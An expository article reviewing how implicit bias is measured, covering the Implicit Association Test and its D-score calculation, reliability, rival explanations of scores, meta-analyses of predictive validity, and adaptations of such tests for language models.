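# Measuring implicit bias through comparative judgement tasks in people and language models

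## What implicit bias means and what makes a test comparative

Implicit bias is a difference in how a person treats or judges social groups that shows on indirect tests, which don't ask the person directly what they think of those groups. Explicit bias is a preference or stereotype that the person reports when asked. The two can differ. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015), Frank believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home, but he may still distrust feedback from female colleagues or hire men over equally qualified women. Neither definition implies that Frank is aware or unaware of what he is doing.

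Psychologists have run experiments on such gaps since the 1960s. Their best-known instrument is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task. More recently, researchers have turned several tests of this kind into prompts for language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many of the tests use comparative judgement, in which the subject compares two people or groups. In others, the subject judges one person at a time and the researcher compares the judgements. The design matters because a small bias can decide a choice between two people while barely changing the judgement of either one alone.

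### From knowing a stereotype to discriminating

People use the word "bias" for at least four things: knowing a stereotype, holding an association, making a biased judgement, and discriminating.

A stereotype is a belief about a group that circulates in a culture. Amodio and Devine (2006) distinguish it from prejudice, which they define as negative feeling toward the group. A person can know a stereotype without believing it. In *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, Devine (1989) asked forty White students to write down the cultural stereotype of Black people, whatever they themselves believed. She then used a questionnaire on racial attitudes to split them into a high-prejudice and a low-prejudice half. Both halves listed much the same things. "Lazy" appeared on 55 percent of the high-prejudice lists and 75 percent of the low-prejudice ones, and "criminal" on 65 and 80 percent. None of the differences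 was statistically reliable, and two judges who read the lists could not tell which half had written them. Devine concluded that the two halves knew the stereotype equally well. That conclusion is a little strong, because a study with about twenty students in each half could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, it is clear enough that people who reject prejudice can describe the stereotype in detail.

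An association is a link in memory that makes one idea bring another to mind. Psychologists infer associations from how fast people respond. Most people respond faster to the word "lazy" after seeing the word "black" than after seeing "white". Someone can have this association and still reject what it implies. Devine argues that children learn stereotypes before they can question them, so the stereotypes come to mind automatically and people who reject them have to push them aside. In one experiment, Devine activated a racial stereotype in a way that gave students no chance to monitor it, then had them judge the ambiguous behaviour of someone whose race was not stated. Both high- and low-prejudice students judged the behaviour in line with the stereotype. In a task where students listed their thoughts deliberately, only low-prejudice students replaced the stereotype with thoughts about equality.

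A judgement of a person is biased when it changes with the group that person belongs to. The National Academies' *Experimental Methods for Assessing Discrimination* (2004) describes a 1980 study in which Sagar and Schofield had Black and White sixth-grade boys read about ambiguous incidents at school, such as one pupil bumping into another in the hallway. The accompanying drawings differed only in the children's race. Boys of both races rated the behaviour as meaner and more threatening when the drawing showed a Black child doing it.

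The boys' opinions in that experiment harmed nobody. Discrimination concerns how people are treated, such as who gets the job, the help or the friendly interview. In experiments published in 1974 and also described by the National Academies, Word and colleagues had White students interview Black and White applicants trained to respond in a standard way. The interviewers sat farther away from the Black applicants, finished sooner and made more speech errors. The judges who scored the interviewers' behaviour could see each applicant's race, though most of the scoring was measuring and counting. The researchers then trained interviewers to treat some White applicants in the same cool manner, and those applicants performed worse.

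Knowing a stereotype does not always lead to biased judgement or discrimination. A teacher may know a stereotype and never apply it, or think less of a pupil because of it and still mark the exam fairly. Discrimination can also happen without biased judgement by the person who carries it out, as when a clerk follows a discriminatory rule. A test that detects associations therefore needs separate evidence before its scores are used to predict discrimination.

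### Why direct questions fall short

Plenty of bias is explicit, so asking people what they think of a group works up to a point. Krosnick, Stark and Scott (2024), in *Report from the NSF Conference on Implicit Bias*, cite a 2008 US election survey in which 45 percent of the White people interviewed face to face rated Black people as less hard-working than White people, and 39 percent rated them as less intelligent.

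People who know that their views are unwelcome can hide them. Others notice a quick negative reaction but leave it out of their answer because they regard it as a stereotype they do not endorse. A person may also report an attitude honestly without realising where it comes from or that it is affecting their decisions. Krosnick and colleagues see little evidence for the stronger claim that people are completely unaware of their own reactions.

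In 1980 the psychologists Crosby, Bromley and Saxe compared the survey results with how White Americans behaved when they had no reason to think race was being studied. Their review covered experiments on helping, aggression and nonverbal communication. White people helped other White people more often than they helped Black people, especially when they did not have to face the person in need. They were more aggressive toward Black people in competitive games or when asked to administer punishment, but only when they were anonymous and safe from retaliation or censure. Their tone of voice and seating distance showed discomfort even when their words were polite. The reviewers concluded that anti-Black bias was more common than surveys indicated.

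It is hard to say how much more common. Discrimination appeared in 44 percent of the helping studies, but the reviewers classified each study as showing discrimination or not by statistical significance, a method that ignores how many people took part and how large the difference was. Saucier, Miller and Doucet, in *Differences in Helping Whites and Blacks* (2005), redid the helping part of the work with effect sizes, using 48 comparisons that covered 14,368 people. They measured the gap between the two groups in standard deviations (d), where zero means equal help. The average was d = 0.03, which indicates no overall discrimination, but individual results ranged from d = −1.48, a large advantage for White recipients, to d = 0.79 in favour of Black recipients.

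The variation followed a pattern, with Black people getting relatively less help when helping took longer, was riskier, was more difficult or demanded more effort, and when the helper stood farther away. Saucier and colleagues take this to mean that people discriminate when they can attribute a refusal to something other than race. The evidence for this interpretation is decent but mixed. Judges' direct ratings of how excusable it would be not to help did not predict discrimination, and discrimination was greater in serious emergencies, when excuses should be harder to find.

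So the 1980 conclusion holds up for certain situations, not for White helpers in general. A review that compares surveys of some people with experiments on others also cannot show that any particular person said one thing and did another.

### Who does the comparing

In a typical helping study, each passer-by meets only one person in need, who is either Black or White, and the researcher later compares how often each group got help. A hypothetical hiring example shows what changes when the subjects make the comparison themselves.

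Suppose that 100 managers would each form an opinion of two equally strong applications, one under the name Mark and one under the name Anna. Most managers would think both applications good enough for an interview, or neither. A few would put one above the bar and the other below it. If they had to choose, they would divide like this:

| Manager's opinion | Managers | Would pick Mark | Would pick Anna |
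|---|---|---|---|
| Both good enough | 46 | 27 | 19 |
| Neither good enough | 46 | 27 | 19 |
| Only Mark good enough | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Only Anna good enough | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 |

If every manager sees both applications and must choose one, Mark wins by 60 to 40. Here the subject makes the comparison. The question is also a forced choice, meaning that it allows no ties or abstentions. The 92 managers who see no difference that would matter for an interview therefore still have to choose someone, and a slight leaning is enough to decide their choice.

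Now suppose two groups of 100 managers have the same mix of opinions. One group sees only Mark's application and the other only Anna's, and each manager decides whether to offer an interview. Mark gets 52 interviews (46 + 6) and Anna gets 48 (46 + 2). The researcher makes the comparison, and the gap is four percentage points instead of twenty. This is a paired test, in which the cases are identical except for the group signal, here the name.

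The 60–40 split and the four-point gap are both relative measures, because each compares the two groups. Mark's interview rate of 52 percent is an absolute measure, because it doesn't depend on Anna. The split among the managers who had to choose gives no absolute information, since they might have thought both applicants were superb or both were hopeless.

In the separate design, no manager sees both names, so none can guess what the study is about by comparing them. But the design needs a larger sample. With 100 managers in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more, in either direction, over half the time. If each manager makes only one decision, the researcher can detect a leaning in the group but cannot tell which managers have it.

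Giving each person many cases avoids that last problem. In the Judgment Bias Task, which Krosnick and colleagues describe, a participant accepts or rejects each of a series of applicants whose qualifications differ in ways that are hard to see. The researcher then checks whether the participant applied a more lenient standard to one group. Each participant judges applicants from both groups, but considers only one application at a time.

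### What a score can show

Reliability is how consistent a test's results are, for example whether it ranks the same people in much the same order on two occasions. Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts a separate outcome, such as a hiring decision. The correlation r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they rise exactly together). An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. If Mark gets 52 interviews and 48 refusals, and Anna gets 48 interviews and 52 refusals, the odds ratio is about 1.17.

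Direct questions predict behaviour weakly, so indirect tests don't have to predict it well to do better. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) cites one review in which stated attitudes rarely correlated with behaviour above r = 0.30 and another in which the average was 0.38. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in behaviour that a straight-line prediction accounts for, here about 9 and 14 percent. Unreliable tests predict behaviour even less well, because measurement error changes how people rank on them.

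Researchers disagree about what indirect tests measure. One influential view is that implicit bias is a hidden attitude. Greenwald and Banaji, who introduced the term "implicit attitude" in 1995, defined such attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that shape how people feel and act. The surprise people often express at their results supports this view, as does the weak correlation between indirect test scores and stated attitudes, which is about r = 0.20 to 0.25 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the correlation could also be weak because the two measures concern different things, such as gender stereotypes in one and warmth toward women in the other.

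Other theorists explain implicit bias without assuming a hidden attitude. They hold that people have learned associations, which affect their answers on quick tests before they have time for second thoughts, but which they can check or overrule when asked directly. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick point out in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (2022) that responses on indirect tests also tend to reflect whether one thing starts or stops another, as well as which things go together. This is a difficulty for the associative view because a bare association does not contain that information.

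De Houwer, in *Implicit Bias is Behavior* (2019), defines implicit bias as behaviour that is automatically influenced by signs of a person's group, rather than as a hidden cause of behaviour. On this definition, a test samples the behaviour under controlled conditions, as a driving simulator does, and how well it predicts behaviour elsewhere depends on how similar the conditions are. Gawronski and colleagues also define bias as behaviour, but reserve "implicit" for cases in which people are unaware of the influence. An IAT score does not meet that standard, because most people who take the test notice themselves slowing down. This is a fair objection to treating a test score as proof of unconscious prejudice, but not to the wider usage, in which a difference between groups on an indirect test is enough to count as implicit bias.

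That wider usage can also cover machines. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating such predictions. Its developers then add alignment training to make it helpful and discourage harmful or prejudiced output. This training directly affects how the model answers when asked whether women are worse at science, so a reassuring answer is weak evidence about how the same model would rank applications.

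A prompt, the text that a user gives the model, can stand in for a test item because it also contains fixed material and requires a response that the researcher can score. The researcher can change Mark to Anna, keep every other word the same and repeat the question a thousand times in fresh conversations, without the model remembering the previous version. Response timing does not carry over to models, so tests that depend on how fast a person presses a key need a different kind of answer from a model, usually a choice of words.

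## The Implicit Association Test and its score

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test with a thought experiment. Someone has to say "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names, as fast as possible, which is easy. Then the rule for names is reversed, so "hello" goes with male faces and female names. Each half of the new rule is simple on its own, but people slow down or make mistakes when they follow both at once, because male names and male faces are already associated in memory. The amount they slow down indicates how strong that association is.

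### Keys, blocks and the reversal

In the race version, items appear one at a time on a screen, and the subject sorts each by pressing a left or right key. Some items are first names that students had judged more typical of Black or of White Americans, such as Latonya and Meredith. The others are pleasant or unpleasant words, such as "lucky" and "poison".

| Step in 1998 | Block in the later version | Left key | Right key |
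|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Black names | White names |
| 2 | 2 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | Black names, pleasant words | White names, unpleasant words |
| 4 | 5 | White names | Black names |
| 5 | 6 and 7 | White names, pleasant words | Black names, unpleasant words |

Participants learn the keys in steps 1 and 2. In step 3, names and words alternate, so each key serves two categories. Step 4 swaps the keys for the names but not the words, and step 5 mixes names and words again using the new keys. The researcher compares response speed in steps 3 and 5. *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji, 2003) describes the version that became standard, which splits steps 3 and 5 each into a practice block of 20 trials and a test block of 40. Versions for language models keep only the pairing of groups with words.

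Half the subjects do the combined tasks in the opposite order, because the order affects the result. In the first experiment, published in 1998, students sorted flowers and insects, or musical instruments and weapons, together with pleasant and unpleasant words. They were faster when flowers or instruments shared a key with pleasant words, by 223 milliseconds if they did that pairing first and 129 if they did it second. Extra practice after the categories switch keys reduces this order effect.

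In the race experiment, 26 White students responded 179 milliseconds faster on average when White names shared a key with pleasant words. On a written rating scale, 19 of the 26 rated Black people equal to or above White people. Eighteen of those 19 still sorted faster with the White and pleasant pairing.

We can't tell from this result whether the students had warm associations with White people, cold ones with Black people, or some mixture. Whenever White names share a key with pleasant words, Black names share the other key with unpleasant words, so both pairings affect the same response times. If w is how positive a person's associations with White people are on balance, and b is the same for Black people, the score roughly tracks w − b. Someone with w = 5 and b = 3 gets the same score as someone with w = −3 and b = −5, although the first has positive associations with both groups and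 the second has negative associations with both. The score is a relative measure, and no way of averaging the two combined tasks can make it absolute.

### From response times to a D score

The 1998 scoring method compared average response times after a logarithmic transformation. It was flawed because people who respond slowly to everything tend to show larger gaps. In 2003, Greenwald and colleagues tested alternatives on thousands of results from a public demonstration website and recommended the D score, which divides each person's gap by the spread of that person's own response times.

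The calculation starts by deleting every response slower than 10 seconds. It also excludes anyone who took less than 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of the trials, since such people are usually hammering the keys without reading. Each error then counts as the average time for correct responses in its block plus 600 milliseconds. If the program makes subjects correct their mistakes, the time they lose doing so can serve as the penalty instead. With M for the average time in a block after penalties, and S for the standard deviation of all response times in a pair of blocks taken together, the score for the order in the table is

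D = ½ × [(M3 − M6) / S3,6 + (M4 − M7) / S4,7]

The subtraction runs in this direction so that a positive score means faster responses when White names go with pleasant words. Take an invented subject, Dana, with these times in milliseconds:

| Block | Names paired with pleasant words | Trials kept | Errors | Mean of correct responses | Mean after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Black | 20 | 2 | 900 | 960 |
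| 4 | Black | 40 | 3 | 775 | 820 |
| 6 | White | 19 | 0 | 810 | 810 |
| 7 | White | 40 | 2 | 700 | 730 |

In block 3 each error counts as 900 + 600 = 1,500, which raises the average to 960. Block 6 has only 19 trials because Dana looked away once and took 12 seconds to respond. If that trial had been included, the block's average would have risen to about 1,370 and the practice half of the score would have changed sign.

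The practice blocks differ by 960 − 810 = 150. If the standard deviation across both blocks is 375, dividing the difference by it gives 0.40. The test blocks differ by 820 − 730 = 90, and dividing by a standard deviation of 300 gives 0.30. Dana's D score is the average of the two ratios, 0.35.

If someone took 50% longer on every trial, both the gap in milliseconds and the spread would grow, so D would stay about the same. In the website data, the average correlation between scores and overall response time fell from 0.16 under the old scoring to 0.04 with D.

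Dana's score of 0.35 is also the average on the race test in a large web sample from *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023), where the standard deviation was 0.42. Whether 0.35 counts as a preference depends on whether zero means no preference, which researchers dispute. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes an argument by Blanton and others that the neutral point on race tests is about half a standard deviation above zero, which would be 0.21 in the web sample. If the scores follow a bell curve, using that neutral point would lower the share of test-takers who count as preferring White people from about 80 percent to 63 percent.

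Defenders answer with a theory of how three linked associations fit together, such as those between oneself and women, women and good, and oneself and good. The theory's predictions should hold only if a score of zero means no difference. In 36 studies with 9,808 people, Cvencek and colleagues found that the neutral point was only 0.005 from where it should be. This is good support for the scoring in general, but it depends on the theory and pools tests on many topics, so the zero of the race test could still be somewhat off.

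### Reliability and the single test-taker

Internal consistency is how well the parts of one test agree, for example whether people who score high on half the trials also score high on the rest. Greenwald and colleagues reported in 2021 that it averages 0.80 across 257 studies, where 1 is perfect. Test-retest reliability, the correlation between scores from two occasions, averages only 0.50 across 58 studies. Axt and colleagues found similar internal consistency, from 0.73 to 0.85 on ten topics, but a retest correlation of 0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.45. Their retests came from web volunteers who happened to get a test on the same topic again, which may be a less controlled setting than most.

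IAT scores are more consistent within a session than between sessions, which means that something shifts a person's scores throughout one session and is gone by the next. Slow changes in attitude are an unlikely cause, because retest scores agree with the original scores about as well after long intervals as within two days. The cause could be a passing state of mind or the way the person happened to settle into the task.

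An individual's score can change considerably on a retest. If scores are normally distributed and the retest correlation is 0.50, someone with the average race score of 0.35 has a 95% chance of scoring between about −0.36 and 1.06 the second time, and about a one in six chance of scoring below zero. With a retest correlation of 0.35, the chance of scoring below zero is closer to one in five. These estimates don't account for people's tendency to score nearer to zero once they have taken the test before.

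In 2021 Greenwald and colleagues, who defend the test, agreed that one result is not accurate enough to diagnose a person's attitude, though it is good enough for comparing groups or studying correlations. They compare it to blood pressure, which researchers measure several times and average. If single tests correlate at r, the average of k tests should have a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For eight tests and r = 0.50 this gives 0.89, the same figure they report for people who took a test eight times over two years. Those tests were about alcohol, however, and associations with drinking may be steadier than associations with race. For eight tests and r = 0.35, the formula gives 0.81.

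### Four explanations of a score

A reliable score would still need an interpretation. The test's inventors interpret it as a measure of the strength of associations. In support of this, scores come out as expected where people's preferences are hardly in doubt, as with flowers and insects, and they differ between people who would be expected to differ. In the second experiment in the 1998 paper, Korean American students responded faster when Korean names shared a key with pleasant words, and Japanese American students responded faster when Japanese names did. The difference was larger among students with more family, friends and language skills from their own background, and the trend lines implied that a student with none of these would show roughly no preference.

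The test also seems less affected than questionnaires by what people want to show. In the three experiments, on flowers, ethnicity and race, students' stated preferences averaged 1.68, 0.49 and 0.30 standard deviations, while their preferences on the test were 1.50, 0.99 and 1.13. Greenwald and colleagues suggested that students were masking their attitudes on the questionnaires, perhaps even from themselves. The students may instead have rejected the associations, as Devine's low-prejudice students did.

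That possibility leads to a rival explanation, that a score reflects what a person knows about the culture, whether or not they agree with it. Results from the age test fit this explanation well. In the 2003 website data, the test showed a very strong average preference for young people over old (1.39 standard deviations), but scores had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's stated preferences.

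Knowledge of a shared culture does not explain scores on political tests well. Supporters of George W. Bush and Al Gore lived in the same country and had heard much the same things about both men, but their scores on a test about the 2000 election correlated 0.79 with their stated preferences. The correlation was lower for the race test, at 0.36, but average scores on that test differ substantially between African Americans and European Americans. Shared cultural knowledge therefore cannot fully explain race scores either, although people within a country also grow up in different communities. Olson and Fazio tried to reduce the influence of other people's opinions by changing the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" to "I like" and "I don't like".

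Salience, the degree to which something stands out, could explain a score even if the person has no opinion about the groups. Unpleasant words tend to stand out against pleasant ones, and a stigmatised group may stand out against the group that people treat as the default. Sorting is easier when everything that stands out shares one key. Unfamiliarity can have a similar effect, and Brendl and colleagues found that a wholly unfamiliar category scores as if people disliked it.

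The test's inventors had raised the familiarity problem themselves, since White students know more people named Meredeth than Latonya. They pointed out that the test showed negative associations with insects and weapons, even though their names are more common in English than those of flowers and instruments. Later experiments showed that the test does not require individual items to be familiar, as long as people can sort them easily. This evidence is stronger against familiarity than against salience as an explanation, because a group can stand out even when everyone knows its name and members.

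Recoding, the broadest of the rival explanations, is the idea that people simplify the task. Meissner and colleagues argue that when flowers and pleasant words share a key, the subject can make one decision, whether something is good or bad, instead of two. When insects and pleasant words share a key, this shortcut fails and the subject has to keep switching between tasks. The difference in difficulty produces a score. Any shared feature can provide the shortcut, including salience, familiarity or colour, and experiments have produced reliable scores this way even with categories that had no prior association.

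Several findings support this account. People who are good at switching between tasks get smaller scores. In the 1998 data, sorting was about as fast in the easy combined task as in the simple tasks with two categories, as expected if subjects had turned it into a simple task. Scores on the flower and instrument tests correlated 0.58 with each other but on average only 0.19 with stated attitudes to the same things. Some of that 0.58 may come from the old scoring, which gave slow responders larger scores, and stated attitudes on the two topics also correlated, at 0.41.

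Researchers can make recoding harder by changing the key assignment unpredictably from trial to trial instead of from block to block. According to Meissner and colleagues, this reduces the signs of recoding and eliminates the effect of block order. It may also discard useful information, because a person who groups flowers with pleasant words as "good things" must think that flowers are good, whereas recoding by salience doesn't show what the person thinks of flowers. Defenders of the standard test reply that researchers can choose items carefully, so that the words share no extra feature with either group, and that no alternative has yet proved better.

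The evidence is consistent with more than one explanation. Associations of some sort clearly contribute, since the election result would make no sense without them. But a score on the race test could also reflect a good deal of cultural knowledge and task strategy, in proportions that may differ from person to person.

### Taking away the second group

The single-category version of the test removes the comparison between groups by showing only one group, along with both kinds of words. In the race version that Axt and colleagues used, Black faces share a key with good words in some blocks and with bad words in others, and White faces never appear. Each block of 48 trials has 14 faces, 14 words that share the faces' key and 20 words that belong on the other key, so that neither key is used much more than the other. In the notation used earlier, the score depends only on b.

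The averages were much smaller than on the standard test. For race, the magnitude was 0.14 instead of 0.35. Axt and colleagues interpret this as a slightly favourable association with Black people, and they report the same for gay, fat, old and disabled people and for Arab Muslims. If they are right, the standard test's preference for White people would not imply a negative association with Black people. But the direction is uncertain, because a negative score has the opposite meaning in their description of the scoring.

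Zero is also harder to interpret in this version. Only one group appears on the screen, but a subject may still be thinking of the other, and the score still depends on how the good and bad words compare with each other. The single-category test isn't clearly more reliable either, with a retest correlation of 0.39. The two versions correlated only 0.26 with each other, but noise alone would limit the correlation between tests this unreliable to about 0.37, so they probably have more in common than the 0.26 suggests.

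### The bias of crowds

In *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg propose treating implicit bias mainly as a feature of situations. They want to explain why one person's scores vary a lot between occasions and predict behaviour weakly, while the average score of a city or region hardly changes over the years and regional averages correlate with racial differences in poverty and infant health. On their account, a score reflects which thoughts come to mind easily during the test, which depends on surroundings such as who holds which jobs, what is on the news and who lives in which street. Individual scores fluctuate because people pass through many situations, but a place's average is stable because its residents are exposed to much the same things year after year. Consistent with this, a regional history of slavery correlates with stronger average anti-Black bias on the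 test today.

The main objection is that averaging removes random error whatever the scores measure. Suppose counties' true averages have a standard deviation of only 0.05, and 1,000 people take the race test in each county every year. If individual scores vary as much as in the web sample, chance would shift a county's average by only about 0.013. County averages would then correlate at about 0.93 from one year to the next, even if entirely different people took the test. This would happen whether individual scores reflected lasting traits or passing situations, so stable county averages are not evidence for either explanation. Connor and Evers argued in 2020 that implicit bias is probably a property of individuals that the test measures noisily, and Greenwald and colleagues endorsed that view in 2021.

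Regional correlations could also arise without people's surroundings causing their scores, because people with similar attitudes may settle in the same places or shape the places they live in.

These objections weaken the evidence for the theory but do not refute it. Someone who takes eight tests over two years usually keeps the same home, job and friends, so a stable average could reflect either a stable situation or a stable trait. Testing people before and after they move would be more informative. In *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes Contributing to Responses*, Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023) statistically split race-test responses into components, using six datasets in which 2,036 people took the test twice. The components related to responding accurately were fairly stable, but the component for associations was not. They conclude that associations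 either depend on context or are stable but hard to measure.

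## How well Implicit Association Test scores predict behaviour

To find out whether scores predict behaviour, researchers give people the test and separately record how they treat members of the groups concerned. Amodio and Devine, for instance, used race scores to predict how far participants would sit from a Black person. A meta-analysis averages the correlations from many such studies, usually giving more weight to larger samples.

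Three meta-analyses dominate the debate. In 2009 Greenwald and colleagues pooled studies on nine topics, including race, shopping, politics and drug use. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2013), by Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, covered only race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2019), by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, covered behaviour toward social groups of all kinds, including women, old people and people with mental illness. Critics of the test wrote the 2013 review, while Greenwald and Banaji worked on the other two.

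| Meta-analysis | Reports | Participants | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009 | 122 | 14,900 | 0.27 |
| Oswald and colleagues, 2013 | 46 | 5,433 | 0.14 |
| Kurdi and colleagues, 2019 | 217 | 36,071 | 0.10 |

### Why the averages differ

Part of the gap between the 2009 and 2013 averages comes from the different topics they cover. The 2009 average correlation for race and other intergroup behaviour was about 0.22, which is the fair figure to compare with the 2013 average of 0.14.

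Most of the rest comes from which correlations the reviewers counted, since one study can yield several. The 2009 team kept those that a standard theory or the study's own authors expected to be positive. In 2013, Oswald and colleagues kept any correlation with an outcome that arguably measured discrimination. For example, Amodio and Devine measured how much people preferred White to Black people and whether they thought a Black student was better at sport than at academic work. Oswald and colleagues included the correlation between the two, but the 2009 team left it out because disliking a group is different from thinking its members are athletic.

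In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (2015), Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek compared the 2009 and 2013 datasets. The 100 correlations that both teams used identically averaged 0.26. Another 52, which only the 2013 team used and the 2009 inclusion rules would have excluded, averaged 0.03. Applying the 2009 rules to the 2013 data raised the average correlation to 0.18, or 0.20 for race alone, close to the 0.24 that the 2009 team found for race.

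The narrower rule is a reasonable way to test a theory, but it can inflate the average correlation if researchers decide what they expected after seeing their results. It also excluded 33 correlations between race scores and how people treated or judged White people, which averaged −0.02. This omission is hard to defend, because a race score depends equally on associations with White people and with Black people. Greenwald and colleagues concede that researchers had no strong theoretical reason to expect those correlations to be zero.

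Oswald and colleagues add that including brain scans had raised the earlier average. In their data, race and ethnicity scores correlated 0.42 with differences in brain activity, but only 0.14 with behaviour such as choosing a partner for a task and 0.07 with subtle behaviour such as posture and facial expression. They argue, rightly, that a difference in brain activity is not discrimination unless it leads to different treatment. The 0.07 correlation also fits poorly with the many theories that predict implicit bias will show most in behaviour people don't monitor.

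### The largest review

Kurdi and colleagues searched more widely than either earlier team. They screened nearly 4,000 reports, requested necessary figures that were missing from 183 studies, and received them for 134. They also kept studies with implausible predictions, such as that racial attitudes would predict smoking, to get a conservative estimate.

The average correlation is 0.10, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.11, but the correlation varies a lot between studies. The 90 percent prediction interval, the range in which the true correlation in a new study should usually fall, is −0.14 to 0.32, so in some settings people with higher bias scores may discriminate slightly less.

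Individual studies provide very little evidence about the settings in which IAT scores predict behaviour better, because the median sample was only 40 people. If the true correlation is 0.10, chance alone will spread the results of studies that size from about −0.22 to 0.40. A researcher would need 782 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. Selective publication does not seem to explain the average correlation, since unpublished results averaged 0.15 and published ones 0.09.

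Implicit Association Test scores predicted behaviour about equally well in laboratories (a correlation of 0.10), real-world settings (0.09) and online (0.09). They predicted it no better when the behaviour was hard to control, or when people were unaware that the researchers were studying discrimination. Theorists had expected these differences to matter. Stated attitudes, by contrast, predicted controllable behaviour better than uncontrollable behaviour.

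The test predicted some behaviour that direct questions did not. With stated attitudes held constant, a difference of one standard deviation in implicit bias was associated with a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in behaviour. The figure for stated attitudes, with implicit bias held constant, was 0.11. Both estimates are tentative, because the calculation corrects for measurement error and most studies did not report how consistent their measures were. Direct questions may also have predicted behaviour unusually poorly in these studies. Oswald and colleagues found that stated attitudes correlated only 0.12 with behaviour in studies of the IAT, whereas two reviews of the wider literature on prejudice had found about 0.25. Researchers had rarely tailored the questions to the behaviour they wanted to predict.

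### Relative scores and relative outcomes

How researchers scored the behaviour did make a difference. Take donations to student groups. A relative rating asks the subject to weigh a Black group against a White group on one scale. For a difference score, the researcher records the donation to each group and subtracts one from the other. A single rating uses the donation to one group and ignores the other. Kurdi and colleagues report these averages:

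| Scoring of the behaviour | Independent effects | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative rating | 24 | 0.151 | 0.057 to 0.242 |
| Difference score | 58 | 0.133 | 0.076 to 0.190 |
| Single rating, stigmatised group | 202 | 0.085 | 0.069 to 0.101 |
| Single rating, other group | 93 | 0.051 | 0.022 to 0.081 |

Some of the intervals overlap, but scoring method mattered in separate models that tested the differences directly. A relative test correlates better with an outcome that is also relative.

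This doesn't mean that people discriminate more when they compare, because a correlation measures how closely scores track behaviour, not how much favouritism there is. Arithmetic alone can produce the pattern. As before, let the score be w − b, where w and b are a person's associations with White and Black people. Suppose that w affects only how the person treats White people and b only how the person treats Black people, equally strongly. Suppose also that w and b vary equally and independently, and that chance affects each treatment separately and equally. The difference in treatment then reflects both parts of the score, while the treatment of one group reflects only one. The score's correlation with the difference is therefore √2, or about 1.4, times as strong as its correlation with either treatment alone, even though the people and their behaviour are the same in both calculations.

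The difference score has a larger advantage if some people are also friendlier to everyone, because general friendliness affects both treatments and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

The figures for relative ratings and difference scores are also too close to show that it matters whether the subject or the researcher does the comparing. Testing this requires experiments in which some people judge candidates together and others judge them one at a time.

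Implicit Association Test scores do not always correlate more strongly with difference scores than with behaviour toward either group alone. Oswald and colleagues found this pattern for race, where the average correlations were 0.22 with difference scores, 0.15 with behaviour toward Black people and −0.01 with behaviour toward White people. For ethnicity, the correlations were 0.07 with difference scores, 0.16 with behaviour toward the minority and 0.18 with behaviour toward the majority. The ethnicity figures come from few samples and have wide margins of error, so they are weak evidence against the overall pattern, but they are a reason not to assume it always holds.

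A better argument for relative outcomes is that discrimination means treating people differently. *A Primer on the benefits of differential treatment analysis* (Carlsson, Agerström and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an experiment by Heider and Skowronski. White students played a game in which they could cooperate with a partner or betray them for personal gain. Students with higher race scores cooperated less with a Black partner (r = −0.21), and the researchers concluded that the test predicted cooperation. But those students also cooperated less with a White partner (r = −0.18). When Blanton and Mitchell reanalysed the data using the difference between partners, the effect disappeared, and Heider and Skowronski published a correction. High scorers were less cooperative in general, so their behaviour toward the Black partner was not evidence of discrimination.

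Single ratings can also make the opposite error and miss discrimination. If high scorers treat Black people much as everyone else does but are especially generous to White people, a study that records only how they treat Black people will not detect the difference.

### A test with one group

However, relative tests do not always predict best. Axt and colleagues compared four indirect measures in 120,882 volunteers from a research website. Two were the standard IAT and its single-category version. The third was evaluative priming, in which a face appears for a fifth of a second before a word that the subject sorts as good or bad. In the fourth, the subject sorts pairs, such as a face and a word, into the four corners of the screen. The study covered ten topics, such as race, age and weight, with 25 outcomes for each.

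| Test | Average correlation with outcomes | Outcomes predicted | Predicted beyond stated attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-category IAT | 0.098 | 76% | 64% |
| Standard IAT | 0.079 | 60% | 35% |
| Sorting paired features | 0.062 | 50% | 23% |
| Evaluative priming | 0.028 | 24% | 8% |

The single-category test predicted outcomes slightly better than the standard test, accounting for about 1 percent of the variation compared with 0.6 percent, based on the squared correlations. The two tests had the same correlation for race (0.12) and nearly the same for sexuality (0.22 and 0.21). The single-category test did better on other topics, such as age, disability and religion.

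All 250 outcomes in the study by Axt and colleagues were self-reports rather than observed behaviour. Participants answered questions about policies, beliefs, past contact with a group, expected reactions to its members and motivation to avoid prejudice. One item was the statement that companies may set a retirement age for older employees. The study therefore compares how well the tests predict what people say, and much of what they say could count as explicit bias. The researchers acknowledge this limit and note that indirect tests might do better at predicting spontaneous behaviour.

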